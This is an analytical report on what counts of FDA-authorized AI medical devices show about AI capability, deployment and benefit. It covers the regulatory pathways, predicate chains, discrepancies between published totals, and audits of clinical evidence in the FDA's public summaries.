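# What counts of cleared AI devices, patents and permits reveal about AI capability and use

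## What is being counted, and what people infer from it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical products companies may sell in the United States, and it keeps a public list of medical devices that use artificial intelligence. The list held 1,614 entries (Mesko, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026) after an update that the agency logged on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). This total is an administrative count, meaning a tally of filings, permits, clearances or registrations that a law or an agency requires. Counts of patents, driverless-car permits and registered AI services are of the same type. Journalists, investors and forecasters often read these numbers as measures of how good AI has become or how widely people use it.

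For years the FDA authorized AI devices without identifying them as AI. Mesko's organization, The Medical Futurist Institute, searched the agency's decisions for AI products and shared its database with the FDA. The agency then published its own list in September 2021, with 343 entries. The oldest entries date from 1995. Mesko's yearly figures stay in single digits until 2015, then reach 80 in 2019, 225 in 2023 and 335 in 2025. The 2026 figure of 181 covers about half a year, since the latest decision on the list is dated 29 June, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs.

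Mesko calls this growth exponential, which somewhat overstates it. Yearly authorizations rose 38% in 2023, 4% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Doubling the count for the first half of 2026 gives a little over 360 for the year, about 8% above 2025, though late additions will probably raise that figure.

### Devices, authorization and the three pathways

In US law, a medical device is roughly a product that its maker intends to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body in some other way, and that does not work mainly through chemical action as a drug does. Software alone can be a device, such as a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. An AI-enabled device is one that the FDA identifies as using AI.

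Authorization means FDA permission to market a device, by any pathway. In a bulletin on an earlier update of the list, the FDA distinguished between 510(k) clearance, a granted De Novo request and premarket approval, though news stories tend to call every such decision an "approval". Each of these decisions allows the device to be sold but doesn't oblige a hospital to buy it.

A 510(k) clearance is named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Regulators grant it when a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, usually without a new clinical trial.

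The De Novo pathway is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate. With no earlier device for comparison, the applicant must show directly that the device is safe and effective. A device authorized this way can serve as a predicate for later ones.

Premarket approval is the strictest pathway. It applies to devices in class III, the highest of the FDA's three risk classes. The maker must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, which often requires trials.

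By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 entries came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. So about 96% of the entries had to show equivalence to an older product.

### How people cite the total

The best-known publication to carry the number is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its medicine chapter charts the FDA count by year and gives a cumulative total of 1,357 as of December 2025. The chapter's highlights include the statement that the FDA authorized 258 AI devices in 2025, but that figure runs only to September. The trade publication MedTech Dive later gave 331 for the year, and Mesko's figure from the September 2026 list is slightly higher. Comparing 258 with the 235 of 2024 gives growth of about 10%, but authorizations actually rose by more than 40%.

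Stanford HAI's chapter is otherwise cautious about what the number means, warning that "FDA clearance does not equal clinical adoption" and that clinical evidence lags behind the authorizations. Other writers treat the count as evidence of adoption. The investment firm BOND reproduced the count from the previous year's AI Index in a 2025 slide deck, calling it a "Rapid Ramp" on a slide about AI adoption. In a letter to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) wrote that radiology has the highest rate of AI "development and deployment" in medicine. The only figure in that sentence is radiology's share of cleared algorithms, which is relevant to development but doesn't show how widely the algorithms are deployed. *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026), a news item in Applied Radiation Oncology, likewise treated a batch of new entries as a sign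 of surging "development and adoption".

This habit began when the FDA first put the list online and the trade press announced it under the headline *New FDA Web Page Spotlights AI/ML Progress*. The FDA claimed much less in its launch bulletin, where it said that it wanted to increase transparency about these products and that the list was not comprehensive. The agency's current page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, repeats that the list is not comprehensive and presents it as a resource for developers, clinicians and patients who want to know which products use AI.

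A narrower reading, limited to the regulatory record itself, is easier to defend. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, from July 2026, describes a study of the list which found that the "cumulative regulatory record" had grown fast, mostly in specialties that rely on images, and the record supports that finding.

### Capability, deployment and benefit

"AI progress in medicine" can refer to at least three quantities. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested under stated conditions. Deployment is how much people use it in ordinary practice, measured in units such as patients, insurance claims or users. Benefit is how much that use improves people's lives.

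An AI system can perform very well on a test of capability without being widely used. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator coordinates several AI agents to work through a diagnosis. Stanford HAI reports that, running on OpenAI's o3 model, it correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for 21 practicing physicians with five to 20 years of experience. The physicians worked without their usual tools, so the gap overstates the system's advantage over a doctor at work, but the result is strong even after a generous correction. The cases came from a journal and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the score does not show how many clinics use the system, if any. The result also did not change the FDA's count, because a benchmark result does not create an entry.

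An entry on the FDA's list gives some information about a device's capability, deployment and benefit, but less than people assume. It shows that the device has some minimum capability, because the FDA reviewed its safety and effectiveness for a stated purpose and found them adequate. It also shows that the maker may sell the device, which is necessary for most use, but not that anyone uses it. It gives almost no information about benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found studies of results such as death or readmission for only three devices.

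### Three ways an indicator fails

An indicator is an easily measured quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure. Electricity consumption can stand in for factory output, for example, because machines need power. The substitution works as long as the two quantities move together, and it helps to know why they do. It can fail because the indicator measures something else, lacks a denominator, or changes when the rules change, and the FDA count has all three problems.

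Each entry records that a company chose to file and that the agency agreed to let it sell the device. Entries do have some connection to technology, because companies rarely pay for a submission unless they have a working product and expect customers. But equivalence to a device already on the market is a weak test of progress. Suppose 50 companies each build a program for spotting lung nodules that is about as good as the existing one. If all of them win clearance, the list grows by 50 but capability stays the same. If instead one company halves its program's error rate, the list grows by one, or by none if the company never files. The cumulative total also keeps rising in years when authorizations fall, so a chart of it will slope upward whatever happens to the field.

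The missing denominator matters most for deployment. The 1,614 entries would be more informative alongside the number of scans that radiologists read each year, or the share of those scans that involve AI. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries, about 76% of the list, but that doesn't show that AI is routine in American radiology departments. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, by the radiology software company Harrison.ai, estimates that AI assists with only around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. The company was campaigning for lighter regulation at the time and had reason to prefer a low number, but even if the true share were ten times higher, AI would still be absent from about 90% of those tasks. The count also gives equal weight to a product used daily at hundreds of hospitals and one that nobody bought.

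Rules change the count by making authorization easier, harder or unnecessary. In July 2017 the FDA began to classify AI software that helps diagnose breast cancer from images as class II, the middle risk class. Vendors could then apply directly for 510(k) clearance and avoid the more rigorous premarket approval (AuntMinnie, *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*). A final order published on 22 January 2020 extended similar treatment to "medical image analyzers" (Federal Register, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*). The order covered programs that detect breast cancer on mammograms, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays (Ridley, *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*).

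Over the same period, the number of new entries per year rose from 27 in 2017 to 65 in 2018, 80 in 2019 and 114 in 2020. Image-recognition software was also improving quickly in those years, and investors were funding companies that made it. Some of the rise must come from better software and some may well come from the cheaper route to market, but we can't tell from the count how much each contributed.

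A more recent proposal would have lowered the number. Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already held a clearance for a product of the relevant type and accepted extra conditions, such as monitoring after sale. The FDA published the petition for comment. In a press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the company put the affected product types at about 15% of the clearances on the AI list. At the 2025 rate, that is roughly 50 entries a year, which is an upper bound on the number exempted because first-time applicants would still have had to file. The exempted products could have gone on sale with no new clearance for the FDA to list, so the chart would have appeared to show a slowdown in medical AI just as selling it became easier.

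The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's reasoning that one clearance does not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes that future devices would need. The FDA's log has a further Federal Register notice on the same exemption, dated 16 September 2026, so anyone extrapolating the list would first need to check the rule's current status.

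### Why forecasters like administrative counts

These counts are popular despite their many defects, mostly for practical reasons. They are public, and anyone can download the FDA's list as a free spreadsheet. They are also dated, which makes it simple to draw a trend. Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, points out that the underlying information was always available in the agency's searchable databases, so a skeptic can look up any entry by its submission number. Tallying a year's authorizations takes minutes, while finding out how many American hospitals use AI on chest scans takes a survey, and the answer will depend on who replied and what they took "use" to mean. Above all, if two forecasters disagree about whether the FDA's list will pass 2,000 entries by the end of 2027, they can check the page on the day and agree on who was right. The main practical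 hazard is the agency's publishing schedule. The FDA did not update the list from September 2024 until July 2025, so a forecasting question that closed in that gap would have been resolved on stale data.

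## How a device is cleared and becomes an entry on the FDA list

BriefCase-Triage, a program from the Israeli company Aidoc, checks CT scans for urgent findings and alerts a specialist when it detects a possible one. The FDA has cleared it repeatedly, mostly for different findings. One clearance, K251195, covers brain aneurysms, weak spots in an artery that can burst. This clearance is a convenient example because it took the usual route for radiology software.

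### Choosing a predicate and arguing for equivalence

A 510(k) applicant begins by choosing a predicate. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, that choice determines the new product's classification, its special controls (extra requirements for a type of class II device) and the safety and effectiveness information the applicant will need. A manufacturer unsure of its choice can ask FDA reviewers before filing.

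BriefCase-Triage has the product code QAS, which covers software that flags suspicious scans for quicker attention. The FDA created this device type in 2018, when it granted a De Novo request for a program that notifies stroke teams of a suspected blockage in a large brain artery. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 85 later clearances under the same code, from 27 manufacturers. A company with a new triage program therefore has many possible predicates, often including its own earlier products.

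The applicant then argues that the two devices are substantially equivalent. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ only in ways that don't raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, according to the FDA criteria in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Intended use can be fairly broad. A program that looks for aneurysms in the head and one that looks for free gas in the abdomen share the code QAS because both bring suspicious scans to a specialist's attention sooner.

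### Tests and decision

The submission describes the device, its software and its cybersecurity, and reports the tests required for that type of device. Aidoc tested the aneurysm version on contrast-enhanced CT scans that six US sites had already taken in routine care. This account comes from *BriefCase-Triage*, a page by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions and republishes the agency's data. Aidoc measured sensitivity, the share of scans with an aneurysm that the program flags, and specificity, the share of scans without one that it does not flag.

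Innolitics also gives results for an earlier version that detects rib fractures. Aidoc's program had to reach an AUC above 0.95, and it reached 0.972, with a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 95.1%. The AUC is the probability that the program scores a random scan with a fracture higher than a random scan without one. These results measure capability under stated conditions, but they are reported in the summary, and the list has no column for them.

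The FDA's database shows that the agency received the aneurysm submission on 17 April 2025 and found the device substantially equivalent 285 days later, on 27 January 2026. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 151 days for 510(k) clearances of AI devices in 2024, so this review was slow. The FDA's clearance letter gives the date of receipt as 22 December 2025, presumably because Aidoc sent further material then. Anyone who read only the letter would think the review took five weeks.

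A 510(k) applicant does not have to show that its device improves patient outcomes, improves on its predicate or agrees with rival products. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that assesses plaque in the heart's arteries, states that clearance certifies equivalence to a predicate but not clinical benefit or comparability between current devices. Two cleared programs could give different answers for the same patient. The FDA's letters also state that a finding of substantial equivalence does not mean the device complies with the other requirements of the law.

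### How the FDA finds AI devices for its list

After clearing a device, the FDA publishes a summary. In *FDA AI Search*, Kavishwar and Lotter (2026) built a search tool for these summaries because the agency's databases offer only basic fields, such as company name and review panel, and PDFs that users cannot search. They found that in about 1% of cases the FDA had released the whole submission, with trade secrets blacked out.

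The FDA compiles the AI list itself, and companies do not apply to be on it. The agency uses its own glossary of digital health and AI to look for AI-related terms in devices' summaries and official classifications. If it has not yet published a device's summary when it collects the data, the device has to wait for a later update.

A company's choice of words can therefore decide whether its product counts as AI. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their clearance summaries. It classed 12.6% as discrepant, meaning that the company advertised AI capabilities that did not match the clearance. A search of the summaries would probably miss many of these products, whether or not they contain much AI.

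The FDA also seems to have changed how it compiles the list. In 2024, when the list had 950 devices, the agency also used material published by manufacturers, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The current page mentions only summaries and classifications, though it qualifies this with "primarily". Nobody has published an estimate of how many entries any such change added or removed.

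### Predicate chains

A cleared device can serve as a predicate for the next one, so clearances form chains. Almarie and colleagues identified the main predicate for 155 of the AI devices cleared in 2024. These devices had 141 different predicates, which had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, though the oldest dated from 2006. All but four of the predicates had come through 510(k) themselves, and so had predicates of their own.

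Almarie and colleagues classed 50 of the 141 predicates, or 35%, as non-AI devices. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because they counted a predicate as AI only if it appeared on the FDA's list, which is incomplete.

Under this test, an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI. Suppose an older program lets a technician trace the outline of the heart by hand on an ultrasound image, and a new one draws the outline automatically. Both have the same intended use, measuring the heart. The AI is a technological difference, which the applicant can address by showing that the automatic outlines are accurate enough. Muehlematter and colleagues traced the predicate networks of AI devices from 2019 to 2021. According to Alshahrani, they found that a substantial proportion originated in devices without AI.

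The FDA also clears some devices against predicates for a different body part or imaging method. Innolitics' *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* includes lung CT software cleared in 2025 against mammography software, and ultrasound video software cleared in 2026 against a CT-based planning tool. Innolitics was looking for predicates that differed greatly from the new device, so these cases are probably not typical.

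Small changes between devices can add up to a large one, because each applicant compares its device with the predicate, not with the first device in the chain. This alone isn't evidence of weak oversight. Alshahrani points out that 510(k) is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of every kind, and the FDA can ask for new tests at each clearance. But it does mean that the standard for clearance depends on what is already on the market.

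De Novo grants come closer to recording something new, since each one on the list created its own product code. The list has only 40, 19 from before 2023 and 21 from 2023 onward. Later 510(k) applicants have reused 22 of the codes for 181 further clearances. A De Novo device is new to the FDA's classification, but the AI in it may be ordinary.

### What one entry represents

Each entry is one authorized submission with its own number, so one product name can cover several entries. The FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage for rib fractures in December 2024, 26 days after receiving a Special 510(k), a shorter submission for manufacturers changing their own cleared devices. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared it again in November 2025 for free gas in the abdomen. A third clearance, for aneurysms, followed in January 2026. Alshahrani found 35 Aidoc entries under only six product names.

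New versions of a device can also add entries to the list. The FDA's clearance letters refer companies to guidance on which software changes need a new 510(k). A major change needs one, unlike most small fixes, and the new clearance is then listed alongside the old one. A company can avoid some new submissions by getting the FDA to authorize a plan for future changes. About 10% of the clearances in Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) included such a plan. If more companies use these plans, AI products could improve faster while adding fewer entries.

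Alshahrani estimated the number of distinct products by removing version numbers and generic words from the device names and then grouping them by manufacturer. This reduced the 1,614 entries to 1,195 devices, or 1.35 entries per device. The estimate is rough and can be too low or too high depending on the purpose. It merges different abilities sold under the same name, such as detecting a rib fracture and detecting an aneurysm, and it counts an old product as new if the company renames it.

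About a quarter of the entries (399) have product codes for imaging equipment, mainly ultrasound machines (136), CT scanners (103) and MRI scanners (100). The AI in these devices typically sharpens the image, reduces noise or helps position the patient, and it does not offer a diagnosis. Alshahrani classified the entries by code without examining each product, so some of the 399 are accessories. Seven large manufacturers, including GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips, hold 72% of these entries. When such a company releases a new scanner with built-in AI, the list grows even if the AI is unchanged from the previous model.

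The number of firms on the FDA's list depends on how company names are grouped. The list contains 816 names, which Alshahrani merged into 559 firms, for example by counting GE's subsidiaries as one. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 576 manufacturers on a version of the list that ended six months earlier. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 740 on the same 1,430 entries as Lee and Youn because they treated every company name as a separate firm. The counts of 559 and 576 are the better guide, so a reasonable estimate is that somewhat under 600 firms have produced about 1,200 products. Well over half of Alshahrani's firms (325 of 559) have a single entry.

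### Why totals for late 2025 disagree

Around the end of 2025, published sources gave four different totals for the list and several figures for the year's authorizations. Most of the differences come from cut-off dates.

| Figure | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,247 in total | Lenz | FDA update of 10 July 2025 |
| 1,357 in total | Stanford HAI | Almost certainly the December 2025 update, with decisions to the end of September |
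| 1,430 in total | Lee and Youn; Golshani and Joseph | Decisions to 30 December 2025 |
| 1,451 in total | The Imaging Wire; Mesko | Described as the end of 2025, but about 20 too high for that date |
| 258 in 2025 | Stanford HAI | January to September |
| 295 in 2025 | Innolitics | The firm's own search, January to November |
| 331 in 2025 | Lee and Youn; MedTech Dive | Full year, on the list as of March 2026 |
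| 335 in 2025 | Alshahrani; Mesko | Full year, on the list as of September 2026 |

The 1,247 figure stayed current for months because the FDA did not update the list again until the first week of December. Murphy reported in *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals* that this update added decisions up to the end of September and took the total past 1,300. Stanford HAI's total of 1,357 fits this version. The later list had 1,430 decisions up to the end of December, and subtracting the 72 from the fourth quarter leaves 1,358, one more than Stanford HAI's total. The December 2025 date that Stanford HAI gives for its total is therefore when the FDA published the list, and the decisions in it run only to the end of September.

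Lee and Youn downloaded the list on 1 March 2026 and kept only decisions made before 2026, leaving 1,430. Golshani and Joseph report the same total but say they retrieved the list on 31 December 2025. That date is probably a mistake, because the December update included decisions only through September.

The 1,451 figure is the hardest to explain. RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI* takes it from the newsletter The Imaging Wire and dates it to the end of December 2025. A later repost, RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*, gives 1,524 devices at the end of March 2026, including 92 authorized in the first quarter. Subtracting those 92 leaves 1,432 for the end of 2025, which is close to 1,430 but 19 short of 1,451.

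The most likely explanation is that the version with 1,451 entries already contained about 20 decisions from early 2026. Lee and Youn mention excluding decisions after their cut-off, which suggests that their download had some. But only 10 of the 21 extra entries were radiology devices, whereas radiology's usual share would give about 16. The FDA may instead have removed duplicates or errors later, and the sources don't establish which explanation is right.

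The count of 295 authorizations for 2025 comes from Innolitics, which used AI to identify the devices and warned that it might have missed some. Innolitics published the figure on 20 December and presented it as the full-year total, but its monthly table stops at November and adds up to 295. The missing month explains most of the gap. For January to September, Innolitics' monthly counts add up to 255, almost the same as Stanford HAI's 258.

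That agreement is partly luck, because the two searches found different sets of devices. Innolitics counted 10 orthopedic clearances in 2025 alone, while Lee and Youn found only five orthopedic entries on the FDA's list for all years through the end of 2025. Innolitics therefore identified at least some products as AI that the FDA did not.

The remaining difference, between 331 and 335, is due to late additions, which used to be much more numerous. IntuitionLabs compared old versions of the list with the September 2026 version. It found that the list had 691 devices on 19 October 2023, while the September 2026 version has 807 decisions dated up to that day. The March 2026 version had 1,524 entries, and only one has since been added for the period it covered. Late additions also affected Almarie and colleagues, who set out to study every device from 2024. When they consulted the list in May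 2025, the FDA had not updated it since the previous September, and they found 168 devices. The list now has 235 for that year.

One discrepancy does not fit this explanation. Lenz counted 253 authorizations for 2024 on the July 2025 list, more than the present count of 235. The numbers have the same digits in a different order, so the discrepancy may be a typing error.

### The yearly series and the specialties

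The table uses the FDA's decision dates as listed in September 2026. The yearly figures are from IntuitionLabs, except the 2015 figure, which is from Mesko.

| Year | New entries | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 | 42 |
| 2016 | 18 | 60 |
| 2017 | 27 | 87 |
| 2018 | 65 | 152 |
| 2019 | 80 | 232 |
| 2020 | 114 | 346 |
| 2021 | 129 | 475 |
| 2022 | 162 | 637 |
| 2023 | 226 | 863 |
| 2024 | 235 | 1,098 |
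| 2025 | 335 | 1,433 |
| 2026 (to 29 June) | 181 | 1,614 |

Mesko's figures for 2021, 2022 and 2023 each differ from these by one, and his full series totals 1,616, two more than the list contains.

Alshahrani fitted a trend to the years 2016 to 2025 and estimated average growth of 35% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44%. He concludes that growth has not slowed, but the latest figures are less clear. The list has 181 decisions for the first half of 2026, only 3% more than the 176 for the first half of 2025. Late additions will probably widen that gap, since the FDA has had a year longer to find the 2025 devices. Still, the first half of 2026 would need about 57 more entries to match the 35% average, and recent additions have been far smaller than that.

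Radiology accounts for 76.2% of all entries. Cardiovascular devices account for 9.5%, neurology for 4.5%, anesthesiology for 1.9%, gastroenterology and urology together for 1.7%, and hematology for 1.4%. Another 12 specialties make up the remaining 4.8%. Counting each product only once lowers radiology's share to 73.5%.

These labels refer to the FDA panel that led the review, which is not always the specialty that uses the device. For instance, stroke software that alerts neurologists is labeled radiology, and most of the recent anesthesiology entries are home tests for sleep apnea or programs that analyze lung sounds. Psychiatry has no entries, but Golshani and Joseph caution that other panels may have reviewed some psychiatric tools.

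Researchers disagree about whether AI is spreading beyond radiology. Lee and Youn report the first significant fall in radiology's share, from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025. Golshani and Joseph examined the same entries year by year and found no sustained downward trend. Both findings fit Alshahrani's reading that the share fell from an unusual peak to about its level for the whole period before 2023. The number of entries in other specialties has grown. Neurology had six in 2020–2022 and has had 53 since, mostly surgical navigation and robotic guidance systems and software that analyzes brain waves or sleep. Entries in gastroenterology and urology rose from four to 22, and 16 of the 22 are programs that detect polyps during a colonoscopy.

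### What the growth consists of

It helps to write the number of new entries in a year as a product of four factors:

new entries = firms that file × submissions per firm × share authorized × share that the FDA's search detects

Small changes in the four factors compound. Authorizations rose by 43% in 2025, and a rise of a little over 9% in each factor would produce the same increase. Published data partly cover the first two factors and barely cover the other two.

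The number of firms has clearly grown. Half of Alshahrani's 559 groups first appeared on the list in 2023 or later, and the 87 groups first authorized in 2025 account for at least 26% of that year's entries. Better AI could well be part of the reason, because a small company can now build a working product that once needed a large research team. But firms also enter when investors have money to spend, or when the FDA lets them avoid premarket approval, as it did by reclassifying imaging software.

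A firm may submit more devices because its AI can do more or because it has updated its products. When Aidoc extends its program to a new finding, the new entry reflects a new ability, though perhaps a modest one. A scanner maker that updates its product line may add entries without adding any new ability. The seven large imaging manufacturers went from 4.5 entries a year in 2016–2019 to about 67 a year since 2023, and this rise accounts for roughly a quarter of the total increase. Some of it must come from real progress in image reconstruction, but some reflects how many models these companies sell.

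The FDA list includes only authorized devices, so it does not show what share of submissions the agency authorizes. That share might rise because the products are better, or because companies and their consultants have learned what reviewers want. Innolitics, for example, sells help with submissions and guarantees clearance to clients that meet its conditions.

The share of AI devices that the FDA's search detects is the one factor unrelated to better AI. It depends on how companies write their summaries and how the agency searches them. The FDA now encourages companies to include information in their summaries that makes AI devices easier to identify, especially those with large language models. If companies do this, the list will grow faster even if their products stay the same.

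## What the FDA's public summaries say about testing

The summaries that the FDA searches for AI terms are also the main public source on how companies tested their devices. Several research teams have read hundreds of these summaries and counted how many report a clinical study. Their audits show that the public documents for over 40% of authorized AI devices report no clinical evidence. News stories often turn this into the broader claim that no such evidence exists for those devices.

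### What a summary must include

According to the FDA's instructions to applicants, a 510(k) application contains performance data "such as bench, animal, or clinical testing (if applicable)". If the decision on equivalence depends partly on performance data, the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the summary to briefly discuss any clinical tests that the company submitted, referenced or relied on. Where applicable, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires the company to describe the people on whom it tested the device and discuss the safety or effectiveness data, including adverse effects and complications.

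A summary that mentions no clinical test is thus some evidence that the company did not rely on one. The evidence is weak, because the discussion can be very brief and the rule doesn't cover tests that a company ran but left out of its application. A company may also publish no summary and instead use a "510(k) statement", which an archived FDA page from 2008 describes as a promise to supply information to anyone within 30 days of a written request.

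Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, distinguish between what manufacturers submit, what FDA reviewers evaluate and what the public can read. Only part of the submitted material becomes public, because of legal and confidentiality limits. They do not estimate how much testing goes unreported. Researchers could estimate this roughly by comparing summaries with the full applications, which the FDA has released in about 1% of cases.

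*Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes an FDA workshop whose participants suggested that the agency's public information may lack the detail people need to make informed decisions. One difficulty is that much of this information is written by or for manufacturers.

### How many summaries report a clinical study

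The most informative audit is *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), because it separates devices reported to have had no clinical performance study from those with no information about one. It covers the FDA's pages and summaries for 903 AI devices listed up to 31 August 2024. These documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%) and explicitly stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%). They gave no indication either way for the remaining 180 (19.9%).

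The summaries for 180 devices don't state whether there was a clinical performance study. The share of all devices with a study is 76% if all 180 had one and 56% if none did. So between 24% and 44% of the devices had no clinical performance study, assuming the explicit statements in the other summaries are correct.

Even where a study exists, the summary may contain little information about it. Windecker and colleagues found no stated design for 259 of the 505 studies. Of the rest, 193 were retrospective, meaning the company used existing data, and only 41 were prospective without randomization, meaning the company collected new data for the study. The other 12, or 2.4% of the reported studies and 1.3% of all 903 devices, were randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the device and who gets usual care.

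A prospective study can reveal problems that a retrospective study, which uses stored data, would miss. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, a medical student at the University of North Carolina, told MedTech Dive about a Duke University team that tested an algorithm for detecting cardiac decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. The team had already run a retrospective study, but it learned that the algorithm's interface needed work when cardiologists used the algorithm and recorded whether they agreed with it.

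The summaries also give limited evidence of capability. Windecker and colleagues found a sensitivity figure for 183 of the 903 devices (about a fifth), a specificity figure for 176 and an AUC for 82. Many of these values were above 0.80, but the documents often lacked a clear description of the patients. Companies have less reason to publish poor results, so the devices without published figures may well perform worse on average.

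*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries for 691 devices that the FDA authorized between September 1995 and July 2023. The summaries reported a study design for 368 devices and a sample size for 323. Sample sizes ranged from 5 to 374,160, with a median of 300. Only 127 summaries gave the number of test sites, and the median was four. Sensitivity appeared in 166 summaries, or 24%, which is close to Windecker's result. Three summaries included patient outcomes such as survival, and five included a measure of efficiency such as time to treatment.

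The figure of over 40% in news stories comes from an older audit. In August 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that 226 of 521 devices authorized from 1995 to 2022 lacked clinical validation data. According to MedTech Dive, 292 devices had such data, with 144 validated retrospectively and 148 prospectively, including 22 in randomized trials. The article does not account for the remaining three devices.

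*Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,016 devices and found that the documents for fewer than 20% mentioned prospective validation. It found no AI-specific detail in the documents for 158 devices. The FDA must have identified many of these as AI from their classification or from other material.

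| Audit | Devices | No clinical evidence reported | Prospective study, including randomized | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature Medicine* audit, via MedTech Dive | 521 | 226 (43%) | 148 (28%) | 22 (4.2%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 323 with no study design (47%) | 53 (7.7%) | 6 (0.9%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 218 explicit and 180 silent (44%) | 53 (5.9%) | 12 (1.3%) |
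| Loganathan and colleagues | 1,016 | Not given | Under 20% | Not given |

All percentages in the table are shares of all the devices in the audit.

### Why the audits disagree

The right-hand columns of the table are hard to reconcile. The FDA mostly adds devices to its list rather than removing them, so Lin and colleagues must have covered nearly all of the 521 devices in the *Nature Medicine* audit. Yet they found six randomized trials, compared with 22 in the audit, and 53 prospective studies, compared with 148. Adding devices can't lower these counts, so the teams must have coded the evidence differently or consulted different documents.

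Much of the gap probably comes from a broad definition of a prospective study. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues counted a test as prospective if it took place in patient care or used data collected after the study began. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that the team would count even a doctor using an AI-assisted ultrasound probe on a patient and rating its usefulness from 1 to 5. Such a test is worth doing, but few readers would expect it when they read that a device was prospectively validated.

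The teams also differed in how much they were willing to infer. Some coders apparently required an explicit statement of a study's timing, while others worked it out from context. The *Nature Medicine* audit placed all 292 validated devices in one category or the other, whereas Windecker and colleagues assigned no design to over half of their studies. Lin and colleagues identified 252 devices with only retrospective data among 691, while Windecker and colleagues found 193 among 903.

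Definitions of "clinical" also vary. The *Nature Medicine* audit required data from real patients. According to Cosmos' *AI medical devices often aren't based on real patient data*, some devices that failed this test had used computer-generated "phantom images" instead. A company that tests its program on stored patient scans could call this nonclinical performance testing in its summary and add that it did no clinical study. One auditor might then record the device as clinically validated, while another might record an explicit "no".

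A missing study is not always a defect. Windecker and colleagues say a clinical study may be unnecessary for software that generates work lists and links scans in a hospital's image archive. Chouffani El Fassi said that many of the devices did not legally need validation data, but argued that the lack of published evidence could slow their adoption.

### When undisclosed evidence becomes absent evidence

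Windecker's 44%, which combines explicit denials and silence, is close to the 43% in the *Nature Medicine* audit. The most likely explanation is that the earlier team grouped silent cases with devices that had no clinical validation, but the definitions differ, so some of the agreement may be luck.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) made the same choice more visibly in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of recalls among 950 devices. They used the FDA's summaries to class each device's validation as "none", retrospective or prospective, with no category for unknown. They then described devices in the "none" group sometimes as "without reported validation" and sometimes as having "lacked clinical validation". The first description is accurate, but a summary can't establish the second.

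Later retellings often drop this distinction entirely. Medical Economics' *Nearly half of FDA-authorized AI tools may provide little benefit* (2024) drew a conclusion about benefit in its headline, though the *Nature Medicine* audit had not measured benefit. Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event* said the FDA had approved hundreds of algorithms without first receiving data on testing methods, safety and efficacy. Lin and colleagues, whose work it described, had read the public summaries and could not know what the companies had given the agency.

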